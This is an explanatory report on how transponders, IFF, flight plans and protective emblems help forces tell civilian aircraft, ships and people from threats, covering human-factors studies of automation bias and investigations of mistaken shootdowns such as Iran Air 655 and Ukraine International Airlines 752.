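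Each digit of a Mode 3/A code runs from 0 to 7, which allows 4,096 codes. That is too few for every aircraft to have its own, so controllers assign a code for one flight and reuse it later. The FAA's *Beacon/ADS-B Systems*, which sets rules for controllers, reserves 7500 for a hijacking, 7600 for a radio failure and 7700 for other emergencies. Mode S instead gives each aircraft its own address. *AMC and GM to Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 1207/2011* (2020), guidance from EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, says that the aircraft operators it covers should meet the Mode S specifications. Many aircraft also carry ADS-B, a transmitter that broadcasts their identity and position without needing an interrogation signal.

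A Mode 3/A reply doesn't prove that an aircraft is civil, because military aircraft reply to the same interrogation. It is better evidence that the contact is not a missile, since anti-ship missiles do not normally carry air-traffic transponders. An altitude report also helps rule out a missile. The hypothetical airliner at 10 km would report about 33,000 feet, and a crew that received the report would have little reason to confuse it with a sea-skimming missile.

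Modes 4 and 5 use cryptography to confirm that a platform is friendly. The question contains coded information, and only a transponder with the current secret key can work out the right answer. NATO now requires Mode 5 for platforms entering an area of operations and calls Mode 4 obsolete. The change was still incomplete when NATO issued its 2024 edition. In that edition, Denmark recorded that some of its aircraft, ships and radars lacked Mode 5, and the Netherlands recorded that it was still introducing it.

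*Mark XIIA Mode 5 IFF*, a report by the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), also describes a feature called lethal interrogation. Just before firing, the shooter sends one last question, and a friendly transponder replies even if its crew has left it on standby. This can save a friendly aircraft whose pilot has forgotten to switch the transponder on. An airliner cannot reply because it has neither the equipment nor the key.

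NATO tells its forces to use lethal interrogation only to prevent friendly fire, not to decide what a contact is. The restriction is important for civilians because airliners do not answer this kind of interrogation. A crew that took the lack of an answer as confirmation that a contact was hostile would misidentify every airliner it questioned.

### What silence shows

A valid encrypted reply is strong evidence that a contact is friendly, because an outsider should not have the key. Boulanin and Verbruggen note that in practice IFF can positively identify only friendly targets. A contact that does not reply to a military interrogation could be a hostile aircraft, a friendly one with a fault, or an airliner with a working transponder, so silence is much weaker evidence of an enemy.

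According to *Identification Equipment*, a ship's crew labels an aircraft that does not respond to interrogation as either "unknown" or "hostile". The crew needs more information about an aircraft labelled unknown, but may be allowed to fire on one labelled hostile. NATO classifies objects as friendly, neutral, hostile or unknown, and asks operators to check the result of an interrogation against at least one other source.

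Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how much silence should count. Let h be the share of contacts that are hostile, and f the share of the remaining contacts that fail to give a readable reply to any question. If hostile contacts never reply, then

P(hostile | silent) = h / (h + (1 − h)f).

In an invented example, 1% of 10,000 contacts are hostile, and all 100 of these stay silent. If 2% of the other 9,900 also fail to give a readable reply, that adds 198 harmless silent contacts. The probability that a silent contact is hostile is then 100/298, or about 34%. A crew that fired at every silent contact would attack about two harmless aircraft for each hostile one.

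The result depends heavily on how common hostile aircraft are. If only 0.1% of the contacts are hostile, they make up 10 of about 210 silent contacts, and the probability that a silent contact is hostile falls to about 5%, even though the equipment performs identically. Silence is still informative, since it raises the probability from 0.1% to 5%, but about 19 out of 20 silent contacts are harmless.

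If 1% of contacts are hostile, more reliable transponders that fail 0.2% of the time instead of 2% would leave only about 20 harmless contacts in 10,000 silent, and the probability that a silent contact is hostile would rise to 83%. Repeating the question helps if interference blocked the first reply, but not if the transponder is broken.

These figures assume that the ship interrogates contacts in civil as well as military modes. Suppose it uses only Mode 5, and the 10,000 contacts are 100 hostile aircraft, 2,000 friendly military aircraft and 7,900 civil aircraft. None of the hostile or civil aircraft reply, and 40 of the friendly ones fail to. In a busy civil airway like this, silence in a military mode is very little evidence that a contact is hostile, because it raises the probability only from 1% to 100/8,040, or about 1.2%.

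### Why replies go missing or mislead

The 2% failure rate is invented, and the official documents on these systems give no general rate to replace it. They do show that failures have many ordinary causes, some of which involve no fault in the aircraft.

Civil transponders have had design defects. EUROCONTROL's *Aircraft Mode S Transponders* (2011), a safety alert from the European air traffic organisation, lists a 2007 case in which a transponder dropped to standby if the pilot took more than five seconds to change the code. In 2006, a defect in another model could make an aircraft disappear from controllers' screens and from other aircraft's collision-warning equipment.

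Under FAA rules, a controller may tell a pilot to put the transponder on standby when the aircraft is about 15 miles from its destination or when the controller's screen is too cluttered. Controllers may also approve some flights with a failed transponder if traffic allows. A military crew watching the same aircraft may not know about these arrangements.

The aircraft can also reply with the wrong information. Pilots sometimes set the wrong code, or briefly select an emergency code while changing digits. The FAA accepts an altitude report as valid if it differs by less than 300 feet from the altitude the pilot gives by radio. An error of that size could, over a few seconds, make a climbing aircraft appear to descend, but it would not make a cruising airliner resemble a low-flying missile.

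When aircraft are close together, their replies can overlap and become unreadable. FlightGlobal, an aviation news outlet, reported that the military system before Mode 5 had problems with this garbling, fading signals and interference from civil air traffic control. Mode 5 transponders wait a random interval before replying, which makes overlaps less likely.

Even when an aircraft replies correctly, the operator can see its reply on another aircraft's track. The FAA warns that if two aircraft broadcast the same address, the system may lose track of one or both. *Mark XIIA Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) Mode 5*, the Pentagon test office's assessment for 2009, reports that early trials of Mode 5 produced false targets and targets that swapped track identities.

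The equipment that sends the identification request can also fail. In a large joint test in 2013, the Navy's Aegis air-defence system could not come online at first because the published instructions for starting its Mode 5 interrogator were wrong. The Navy later corrected the manuals. DOT&E reported that, in the same test, some command systems could not pass Mode 5 identifications over the military data network because they used different versions of its message standard. As a result, one unit might know that an aircraft was friendly while another did not.

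These tests took place more than a decade ago and were meant to find faults before full deployment, so they don't show how often Mode 5 fails today. But IFF equipment can still fail without the crew knowing. In December 2024 the watch on the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* did not know that its IFF was malfunctioning when the ship shot down an American F-18, according to The Washington Times (2025). Friendly aircraft remain at risk even with encrypted transponders available. CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* reports that another American aircraft shot down an F-16 on 4 December 2026, though the preliminary findings do not say whether IFF played a part.

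### Flight plans, corridors and closed airspace

The weapons that must react fastest often don't use identification friend or foe (IFF). Boulanin and Verbruggen found IFF to be common on missile defence systems but uncommon on close-in weapon systems, and Phalanx ignores transponder replies. An airliner's protection from such a weapon then depends on the crew, other sensors and arrangements made before the aircraft appeared.

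In what NATO calls procedural identification, operators compare a contact's altitude, speed and route with the movements that planners expect. An aircraft that follows a filed flight plan along an air corridor at the planned time is probably the aircraft in the plan, even if its transponder has failed. This works only if the military has the civil flight plans in advance. NATO has a separate method for objects that give no reply, which is to match their signatures. This is automatic target recognition, though NATO uses another name for it.

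Flight plans would make a large difference to the invented example. Suppose operators can match 90% of the 198 harmless silent contacts to a filed plan, and no hostile contact matches one. That clears 178 aircraft. The remaining 20 or so are now among only 120 unexplained contacts, 83% of which are hostile, so an airliner that has lost its transponder and left its planned route is in much more danger than one that has only lost its transponder.

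Closing airspace protects airliners further by keeping them away from the weapons, but it also gives a crew more reason to suspect any that stray in. If a closure removes nine-tenths of the harmless traffic while the number of hostile aircraft stays the same, the hostile share rises from 0.1% to about 1%. The probability that a silent contact is hostile then rises from about 5% to about a third, with no change in the transponders or the interrogator.

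The closure also has to cover all the dangerous airspace. When a missile hit Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine in 2014, the airliner was at 33,000 feet, and Ukraine had closed the airspace only up to 32,000. No state can close airspace over the high seas to foreign airliners as it can over its own territory. A navy there can publish warnings about a dangerous area, and a crew can call an aircraft on the emergency radio frequency, but the call helps only if the pilots are listening and realise it is for them.

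A sample NATO table for planners gives civil flights more protection than NATO's own aircraft. It allows no risk to civil aviation from any military system under any circumstances. For crewed military aircraft near artillery fire, it sets minimum distances but permits exceptions when troops in contact with the enemy need immediate support. The table gives planners a standard to aim for but is not evidence that they meet it. NATO also acknowledges that restricting air-defence weapons may let enemy aircraft or missiles get through without being fired at.

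### Ships, emblems and people on land

The nearest equivalent for merchant ships is the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which broadcasts a ship's identity, type, position, course and speed by radio. International rules require it on passenger ships and on most large cargo ships that sail between countries. Many small fishing boats don't carry it, and warships are exempt. A captain may also switch it off when broadcasting the ship's position would endanger the ship, for example by exposing it to pirates. The lack of a signal is therefore at least as ambiguous for a ship as for an aircraft.

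AIS has no equivalent of Mode 5's encrypted reply. The crew enters some of the information by hand, and an ordinary receiver cannot verify it. Even an accurate broadcast does not settle whether a ship is a military objective, since a ferry hired to carry troops and its sister ship in civilian service can both truthfully report that they are ferries.

Protective emblems convey something closer to legal status. The red cross, red crescent and red crystal identify medical personnel, vehicles and buildings that both sides must respect, whereas an IFF reply identifies a friend to one side only. A hospital is legally protected even without an emblem, and a commander may leave it unmarked to avoid revealing a position.

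An emblem protects against a weapon only if the weapon's sensors can detect it and its software takes account of it. Red paint on a white roof may be obvious to a pilot in daylight but invisible to a radar or a heat-sensing camera. An annex to Additional Protocol I partly addresses this problem by allowing emblems made of materials that instruments can detect. It also provides for a flashing blue light on medical aircraft and lets the parties to a conflict reserve a transponder code for them. Such a code would be the closest equivalent to an IFF reply that indicates protected status, but both sides would have to know it and act on it.

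The International Committee of the Red Cross has proposed a digital emblem, a machine-readable mark for the computers and networks of medical and humanitarian organisations. Its main purpose is to let people conducting cyber operations recognise those systems and leave them alone. Unlike a painted emblem, a digital one could include proof that a recognised authority issued it. It could also help an attacker who ignores the law find hospitals' computers. It would not protect an ambulance on a road unless somebody extended it to vehicles and built weapons that could detect it and hold fire.

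Most civilians on land have no equivalent. A family car carries no transponder that a weapon can query, and the law provides no general emblem for ordinary civilians or their homes. Additional Protocol I instead requires combatants to distinguish themselves from the civilian population when they attack or prepare to attack. An IFF system treats a contact as unconfirmed until it replies correctly, which reverses the Protocol's presumption of civilian status. If designers applied the same rule on land, almost every civilian vehicle would count as unconfirmed.

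Aid organisations try to help armed forces identify their vehicles by painting their names on them and sharing their routes in advance. In April 2024 Israeli drones killed seven workers of the charity World Central Kitchen in Gaza. The charity had coordinated the convoy's route with the Israeli army and put its logo on the roofs of the cars, but the army said that the drone operators could not see the logos at night.

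## Experiments on how people judge radar contacts and machine advice

When transponders and flight plans don't identify a radar contact, an operator has to judge it from other evidence. Researchers have studied how trained crews weigh that evidence and what people do when a machine gives them an answer. The two lines of research rarely overlap, because the first looked closely at real air-defence personnel and the second has mostly used simplified tasks.

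### The cues that air-defence crews use

The US Navy began this research after the crew of the USS *Stark* failed to recognise a threat and the crew of the USS *Vincennes* mistook a harmless aircraft for one, both in the late 1980s. Navy researchers built a prototype display that listed the evidence for and against the current assessment of an aircraft. Experienced personnel thought the display's method of ranking threats was too simple, so the Navy commissioned further studies of how people assess threats. *Air Threat Assessment* (Liebhaber and Feher, 2002) summarises the results.

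The participants had spent an average of three and a half years at sea in air-defence roles on ships with the Aegis system. The researchers first analysed how these people assessed aircraft, then ran experiments in which they rated the threat from particular tracks. They identified 18 cues, of which a participant typically used between 6 and 13. The six with the most weight were, in order:

1. origin, meaning the country the aircraft most likely came from
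2. IFF mode
3. intelligence reports
4. altitude
5. nearness to an airlane, a known commercial air route
6. radar signature, the emissions that suggest which radar the aircraft carries

Speed, course, range and closest point of approach were also among the cues, but none ranked in the top six. The Phalanx checklist is almost the reverse, since it consists of speed and path. Three of the crews' six main cues (origin, intelligence and airlanes) depend on information the ship's radar cannot supply by itself.

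The weights show how often and how early people looked at a cue, not how well the cue separates airliners from attackers. For example, origin could mislead a crew when an airliner takes off from an airport that an air force also uses.

### Judging an aircraft against a template

Participants first assumed a type of aircraft, such as a commercial airliner or a tactical military aircraft, rather than adding up the evidence and then deciding. The assumption determined which cues they checked and what values they expected. Liebhaber and Feher call this set of expectations a template. Each template also had a starting threat rating, which went up or down as the data came in.

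The researchers found no evidence that participants switched to another template when a reading did not fit the one they were using. In about 36% of such cases, participants explained the reading away, either by giving it another cause or by guessing at the aircraft's intent. A single surprising value among the top six cues could change the threat rating, even if the overall pattern changed little.

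The hypothetical airliner from the earlier section shows why the starting assumption matters. Suppose it turns 5 degrees and leaves its airlane while still sending a civil transponder code. An operator who began with the airliner template might attribute the turn to a storm, while one who began with the fighter template would find the turn unsurprising and might explain the code as a trick. Both have the same data, and more of the same kind may not lead them to agree.

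Even the right template only partly protects an airliner. Participants gave lower threat ratings to aircraft that matched the template for their type, so an airliner that is off course or descending with a fault looks more threatening. The studies did not examine how people choose a template, which is probably the most important step for an airliner.

### An algorithm that agrees with experts

The researchers turned these findings into a rule-based algorithm. It starts from a template and checks the six main cues. If all six are as expected, it stops. Otherwise it checks the template's remaining cues until the contact fits the template again or no cues are left, adjusting a threat rating from 1 to 7 as it goes. For an aircraft near a coast, a speed of 250 knots adds 0.2 to the rating and 500 knots adds 1.8. The hypothetical airliner's 230 m/s is about 447 knots, so under the same rule an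 ordinary cruising speed would raise its threat rating.

Liebhaber and Feher compared the algorithm's ratings with those of 17 experienced participants and found a correlation of 0.708 (p = 0.022), which means the two sets of ratings share about half their variation. The algorithm's ratings fell within the range of disagreement among the experts. The test was small, since that correlation and p-value together imply only about ten pairs of ratings, presumably one for each of ten tracks.

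A larger test of this kind would still measure the algorithm's agreement with experts, not its accuracy. If experts tend to overrate the threat from a straying airliner, an algorithm that makes the same mistake will correlate better with them. Like the experts, the algorithm rated enemy tracks higher than friendly ones, but Liebhaber and Feher report no error rate for civil aircraft.

The proposed display was meant to counter some weaknesses in human judgement. It would show every cue the algorithm used, with bars for how much each had raised or lowered the threat rating, so that operators would not rely only on the first few. It would describe the threat as high, medium or low, because air-defence officers thought a number implied too much precision. Liebhaber and Feher had not yet run a usability study of whether operators made better decisions with it.

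### Cadets, the public and wrong advice

A machine's label is another piece of evidence, and people can give it too much or too little weight. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubt. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice despite good reason to follow it.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested for both among 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. It compared the cadets with 702 members of the public aged 25 or under who had attended university. The public sample came from *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), which surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries.

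Participants had to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy's, using the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. In the harder rounds, one feature was completely hidden. After each first answer, most participants received a recommendation and could change their answer.

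The recommendation came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and the researchers described the source as either extensively tested and trained or still in training. The recommendation was randomly right or wrong. These three variations made eight conditions, and in a ninth, participants received no advice. The analysis of errors used only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide.

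| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| People | 236 | 702 |
| Answers in all ten rounds | 2,360 | 7,020 |
| Answers in the error analysis | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to follow wrong AI advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Counted as rejecting correct AI advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The last row gives the most useful measure of automation bias because its estimates cover only wrong advice and adjust for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. The 3.9% and 9.0% are shares of all answers, including those where the advice was right. On either measure, the cadets followed wrong advice about half as often as the public did.

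The figures for rejecting correct advice are harder to interpret. Advice was correct in about half the rounds, so 229 rejections out of roughly 258 would mean that cadets rejected nearly 90% of correct advice. The figure is probably this high because the study counts advice as followed only if the participant switched answers. The 516 answers are close to the number expected from all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. If so, a cadet who was right and kept the answer after the AI agreed would seem to count as rejecting the advice. Kahn and colleagues caution that their measure cannot separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's first answer.

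Cadets also responded to how well tested the adviser was. They switched their answers in 8.5% of cases when it was well tested and 4.6% when it was still in training, while the public barely distinguished between the two. One suggested explanation for the cadets' better results is their military education and experience with AI. But participants' background in AI did not predict their errors once the analysis controlled for group. The groups also differed in that the cadets had volunteered from a single course and took the survey in 2025, while the public took it in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

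The cadets were also more skilled at the task than the public. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to listen to advice. The gap remained after statistical adjustment for practice scores, though five practice rounds are a rough measure of ability.

Horowitz and Kahn's larger survey suggests that a little knowledge of AI can increase reliance on it. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. Half of the advice was correct, so switching was not always a mistake.

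### Why other experiments found different results

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found much stronger deference. Participants saw eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, marked with symbols for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said from memory which symbol it had carried, heard a robot's opinion, answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. They did not know that the robot's opinions were random.

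When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification in 58.3% of cases in the first experiment (135 participants) and 67.3% in the second (423 participants). Accuracy in those cases fell from 72.1% to 53.8% in the first experiment and from 65.0% to 41.3% in the second. Participants were less willing to reverse an identification of civilians than one of enemies.

The results probably differ from the West Point results largely because of what participants could check. In the easier aircraft rounds, they could see the evidence in the picture. In the drone task the evidence had disappeared, so they had only an uncertain memory to weigh against the robot's advice. A crew that sees only a label on a screen is in a position closer to the drone task. Holbrook and colleagues stress that their task did not resemble real military procedure and that they did not test military personnel.

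Two studies of military participants found little or no automation bias. In one, Israeli researchers and a colleague in the United States built a replica of a targeting system that recommends strikes. The study tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments, according to *AI for Military Support* (2026), a blog post that reproduces its abstract. Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the system. The gap was largest when the strike would cause high collateral damage and disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

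This is good evidence against the idea that soldiers automatically defer to machines. But it compares trust in a machine with trust in an officer, and people could trust the machine less and still approve too many of its targets. More detailed explanations can help someone spot a bad recommendation, but they can also make that person more willing to approve it.

For *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues showed Australian officer cadets videos of a person approaching a friendly soldier in 2024 and asked them to shoot only if the person showed hostile intent. The videos had correct labels, incorrect labels or none. The labels had no significant effect on the decisions of 54 cadets who saw clear videos or of 27 others who saw blurred ones. With only 27 people, the blurred-video test could easily have missed a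 moderate effect.

The object the person carried mattered far more. In one set of clear videos, the estimated chance of a correct decision was 93.7% when the person held a rifle and 32.1% when the person held an unusually shaped camera, so cadets would have shot the person with the camera about two times in three. The cadets usually felt confident even when they were wrong. They mistook a harmless object for a weapon because of its shape, as a coarse signature test can, and a correct label did not measurably help.

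### A person as a check on a checklist

A second opinion is most useful when it draws on different evidence. If an operator judges an airliner by the speed and course that the software has already used, both are likely to make the same mistake. In the Navy studies, experienced crews looked first at origin, intelligence and airlanes, which is some reason for optimism. But the studies also suggest that once a label such as "fighter" has brought a template to mind, the operator may use that extra evidence to explain the label instead of testing it. No experiment here directly tested the combination of a machine's label and an operator's separate evidence.

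*Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* (2024) describes five earlier experiments in which an algorithm helped people compare photographs of faces. People did better with this help when the algorithm was more than 90.5% accurate, but they still did worse than the algorithm alone, because they overturned some of its correct decisions and missed some of its errors.

An invented example shows how this happens. Suppose software labels 1,000 contacts and gets 50 wrong. An operator corrects 40 of those errors but also overturns 5% of the 950 correct labels. That adds about 48 new errors to the 10 left uncorrected, for a total of about 58. The higher total does not necessarily mean more danger to civilians. If the operator can only veto an attack, none of the new errors can cause an attack on an airliner, although some may leave the ship undefended against a missile.

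The experiments therefore suggest that a person can catch some mistakes, and does so better with skill at the task, time to use it and evidence independent of the label. They give no single figure for how many mistaken attacks such a person would prevent. The aircraft task had only friends and enemies, with no civilian category, so its 8.3% result does not apply directly to airliners.

### What a laboratory task leaves out

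Some features of these experiments probably exaggerate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of the bias in nine of the studies it collected and no evidence in four. Those four all tested experts on tasks that fitted their work. Many of the nine used paid online workers, who had no stake in the result and an incentive to finish quickly.

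Frequent wrong advice, however, may have made participants more skeptical than operators would be at sea. In the West Point experiment, half of the advice was wrong, and many of the Australian cadets stopped trusting the labels after spotting the first mistake. An operator at sea may see hundreds of correct labels before a wrong one. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate machines than with machines whose accuracy varied. Operators may therefore check a good system less carefully on the rare occasion when it labels an airliner as a fighter.

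The time pressure in the laboratory is also unusual, because participants have seven seconds but only one aircraft to look at. Liebhaber and Feher describe a ship's combat information centre with more than 20 consoles, where people follow many aircraft at once, listen to several conversations, prepare reports and copy important data onto whiteboards by hand. They also work as a team, so one person's mistaken label can become everyone else's starting assumption, whereas the experiments on machine advice tested people one at a time.

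Operators also tire on long watches. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* tested people who searched for undersea threats using software that pointed out possible targets. The software did not improve detection or classification when participants were alert. As they grew tired, their detection held up with its help, but they became more confident in their false alarms, which makes operators less likely to reconsider such errors.

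The most important thing missing from the laboratory experiments is fear. Participants could hold fire without risk to themselves, which may partly explain why they were reluctant to reverse an identification of civilians. On a warship, holding fire against a real missile could kill the operator and the rest of the crew. That danger might make people check the evidence more carefully or accept the first label that justifies firing, and researchers cannot ethically recreate it to find out.

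## What investigations of mistaken shootdowns found

Experiments can't put crews in real danger, so the best evidence of how people identify aircraft under threat comes from investigations of mistaken shootdowns. For each case, this section describes what the sensors and rules reported, what IFF showed, what the people did, and where the error arose. Some of the victims were civilians and others were friendly aircrew.

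| Aircraft | Date | Who fired | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Civil airliners** | | | |
| Iran Air 655 | July 1988 | US cruiser *Vincennes* | 290 |
| Ukraine International Airlines 752 | January 2020 | Iranian missile battery | 176 |
| Azerbaijan Airlines 8243 | December 2024 | Not established by investigators | 38 |
| **Friendly military aircraft** | | | |
| British Tornado | March 2003 | US Patriot battery | 2 |
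| US F/A-18 | April 2003 | US Patriot battery | 1 |
| US F/A-18F | December 2024 | US cruiser *Gettysburg* | 0 |
| Three US F-15Es | March 2026 | Kuwaiti forces | 0 |

The airliners account for 504 of the 507 deaths, largely because an airliner carries many people and has no ejection seats.

### Iran Air Flight 655

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz. During the battle, Flight 655 took off for Dubai, 27 minutes late. It left from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used. The ship's radar detected the plane at 47 nautical miles (87 km). About seven minutes later, two missiles from the *Vincennes* destroyed it.

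In *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), Rear Admiral Fogarty, who led the US military's inquiry, compared the crew's testimony with data tapes from the ship's Aegis air-defence system. The tapes show an ordinary departure. The airliner climbed steadily to 13,500 feet, flew at about 380 knots and stayed inside its 20-nautical-mile-wide airway, about 3.4 nautical miles from the centre line.

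Aegis measured all this correctly but did not identify the type of aircraft, and its radar operators could not tell a large aircraft from a small one. A crew member labelled the contact "unknown, assumed enemy" as it crossed the coast. Speed was little help in distinguishing an airliner from a fighter, because an Airbus of this type normally climbed at 350 to 370 knots and Iranian F-14 fighters patrolled at 350 to 400.

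The captain's reasons for firing included a constant bearing with decreasing range, which means that an aircraft is on course to reach the ship. The recorded bearing from the ship was steady at first, at 025 degrees at 34 nautical miles and 024 at 28, but then shifted to 018 at 16 nautical miles and 010 at 10. At 10 nautical miles, the airliner was on a course of about 211 degrees, 21 degrees off the 190-degree direction to the ship. On that course, it would have come no closer than about 3.6 nautical miles (10 × sin 21°) to a stationary ship.

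That would not have been enough to rule out an attack under a cautious rule. Fogarty lists an Iranian air-launched missile with a range of up to 13 nautical miles, and a real attacker could also have changed course. But intelligence available to the ship indicated that an F-14 had to come within 2 nautical miles to drop ordinary bombs.

The tapes contain only one IFF code from the flight, 6760 in the mode that civil and military aircraft share. Yet the identification supervisor reported a military code, 1100 in Mode 2, which American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. Fogarty traced this to how a separate IFF display worked. The supervisor had selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The symbol on the screen moved with the aircraft, but the small area from which the display accepted replies stayed near the airport until somebody moved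 it by hand.

Unusual air layers that day could carry radio signals well beyond their normal range, and Fogarty concluded that the reply could have come from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. The code appeared only briefly, and when another operator challenged the contact again, only the shared-mode code came back. By then several people had heard "F-14" over the ship's internal circuits, and an operator had given the contact that label on the large screens.

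One officer stood up and told the captain that the contact might be a commercial aircraft. The captain raised a hand to acknowledge him. He was also directing the gun battle, and one of the ship's two main guns had jammed. The ship was turning so sharply at 30 knots that books and equipment fell off desks. The captain had planned to fire at 20 nautical miles but held off because the ship had detected no radar emissions from a fighter, though it had also detected none from the airliner's weather radar.

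Then the tactical information coordinator, who monitored the air picture, began reporting that the aircraft was descending and speeding up, although his own console would have shown it climbing. The captain's air-defence adviser passed the reports on without checking the altitude on the display in front of him. The big screens the senior officers watched could not show altitude in real time. The captain fired about 3 minutes and 40 seconds after learning of the possible threat.

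Fogarty could not fully explain the false reports. A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is sure of what is happening unconsciously distorts data to fit. This resembles the template reasoning in the Navy's later studies of air-defence crews. Fogarty also considered two simpler explanations. The coordinator may have called out falling distances that his listeners took for altitudes, or he may have misread the distance as the altitude.

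Inaccurate memories made the reconstruction harder. Several crew members remembered the aircraft being at 7,800 feet when the missiles were launched, but the tapes show that it reached that altitude 33 seconds after the first missile struck, as it fell towards the sea.

The crew of a nearby frigate, USS *Sides*, judged the same aircraft differently. Two crew members thought it was a regular civil flight and said they had told an officer, but he did not remember hearing this. The captain considered the aircraft no threat, partly because of its path and partly because he doubted that an F-14 could do much harm to a ship. He may therefore have reached this safer conclusion without recognising that the aircraft was an airliner.

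The warnings gave the pilots little chance to correct the mistake. The *Vincennes* sent five on a military distress frequency and four on the international civil one. Fogarty thought the pilots were probably too busy with take-off and air-traffic control to monitor the civil frequency. Pilots who heard a warning to an "unidentified aircraft" with a given course and speed might not have realised it was for them. Only the last warning, from the *Sides*, included the code 6760, which the pilots could have recognised as their own.

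Senior officers disagreed about how much the crew's errors mattered. Fogarty wrote that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's data system. General George Crist, head of US Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought that was unlikely. He believed the contact would still have been "unidentified, assumed hostile" without the F-14 label, and that the crew would have treated it the same way.

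Crowe's argument is plausible, but it only moves the error elsewhere. If an unidentified aircraft counts as hostile until somebody proves otherwise, correct measurements offer an airliner little protection. An automatic checklist based only on movement would not necessarily have spared this one either, since it was closing on the ship at a speed typical of a fighter on patrol. The ship's data were accurate, but somebody still had to infer from them that the aircraft was civilian, and the best evidence for that was its steady climb in an airway with a civil transponder code.

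### Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752

A Revolutionary Guard missile battery shot down a Boeing 737 shortly after it took off from Tehran on 8 January 2020, killing all 176 people on board. Iranian forces were expecting an American counterstrike and seem to have mistaken the airliner for a missile, according to the Jersey Evening Post. In their final report, published in March 2021, Iran's civil aviation investigators found that the crew had moved the battery and not properly reoriented it. The crew then misidentified the flight, could not reach their command centre, and fired twice without approval from a superior.

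Ahram Online's *Iran's final report blames air defence operator error for Ukraine plane crash* identifies the radar's misalignment as the key human error. Misalignment rotates the whole radar picture around the battery. If the crew's north mark is wrong by 90 degrees, an aircraft to the west appears to the north or south, and its course appears rotated by the same angle. The software can still correctly calculate how close the aircraft will pass, because rotating the aircraft's position and velocity together leaves their scalar product unchanged.

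Because of the alignment error, the crew can no longer compare the contact with a map. An airliner climbing away from the airport on a normal route appears to be somewhere else, perhaps coming from a direction in which the crew expects an attack. Its apparent path matches no air corridor or flight plan, which makes it look less like an airliner. A checklist that used only movement relative to the battery would have given the same result with or without the alignment error.

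Nothing in the Iranian findings suggests that a silent transponder caused the shootdown. Ahram Online quotes the investigators' conclusion that the flight's operation had no role in the battery's error. The rules evidently required approval from outside the battery before firing, but the link to headquarters had failed and the crew fired anyway. With a working link, an operator could have asked headquarters about scheduled departures, whatever the transponder showed.

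The airliner should not have been near an alert missile battery. According to *Mistaken Identity* (Werfelman, 2021), investigators concluded that ineffective risk management had failed to protect the flight. The Jersey Evening Post reports that a change in the alert level of Iran's air defences had allowed scheduled flights to resume. The authorities had therefore left hundreds of people relying on a few operators to identify each departure correctly.

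The findings came from Iran, whose own forces had fired. Iran International's *Ukrainian Flight Shot Down As Misidentified Target, Iran Final Report Claims* gives the report's length as 285 pages. Ukraine's foreign minister called the report a cynical attempt to hide the true reasons for the crash, according to Sawt Beirut. In the Government of Canada's *The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752*, Prime Minister Justin Trudeau writes that Iran conceded responsibility only after Canada had announced intelligence showing that an Iranian missile was to blame. The admissions about the misaligned radar and the unauthorised shots are fairly credible because they embarrassed Iran. It is much harder to judge whether anyone above the battery's crew was also at fault.

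### Azerbaijan Airlines Flight 8243

On 25 December 2024, an Embraer 190 flying from Baku to Grozny, in Russia, crashed near Aktau in Kazakhstan, killing 38 of the 67 people on board. Four days later, Azerbaijan's president, Ilham Aliyev, accused Russia of firing at the aircraft and trying to cover up the cause, Fortune (2024) reported.

Kazakhstan led the investigation into the Azerbaijan Airlines crash. According to Meduza's *Kazakhstan releases preliminary report on Azerbaijan Airlines plane crash* (2025), a pilot at first suggested a bird strike and later reported a strong impact. Investigators advised airlines to assess the risk of flying where GPS signals drop out. Losing GPS can also affect identification, because many airliners use it to determine the position they broadcast. Russia's aviation agency replied that the preliminary report reached no conclusion about the cause.

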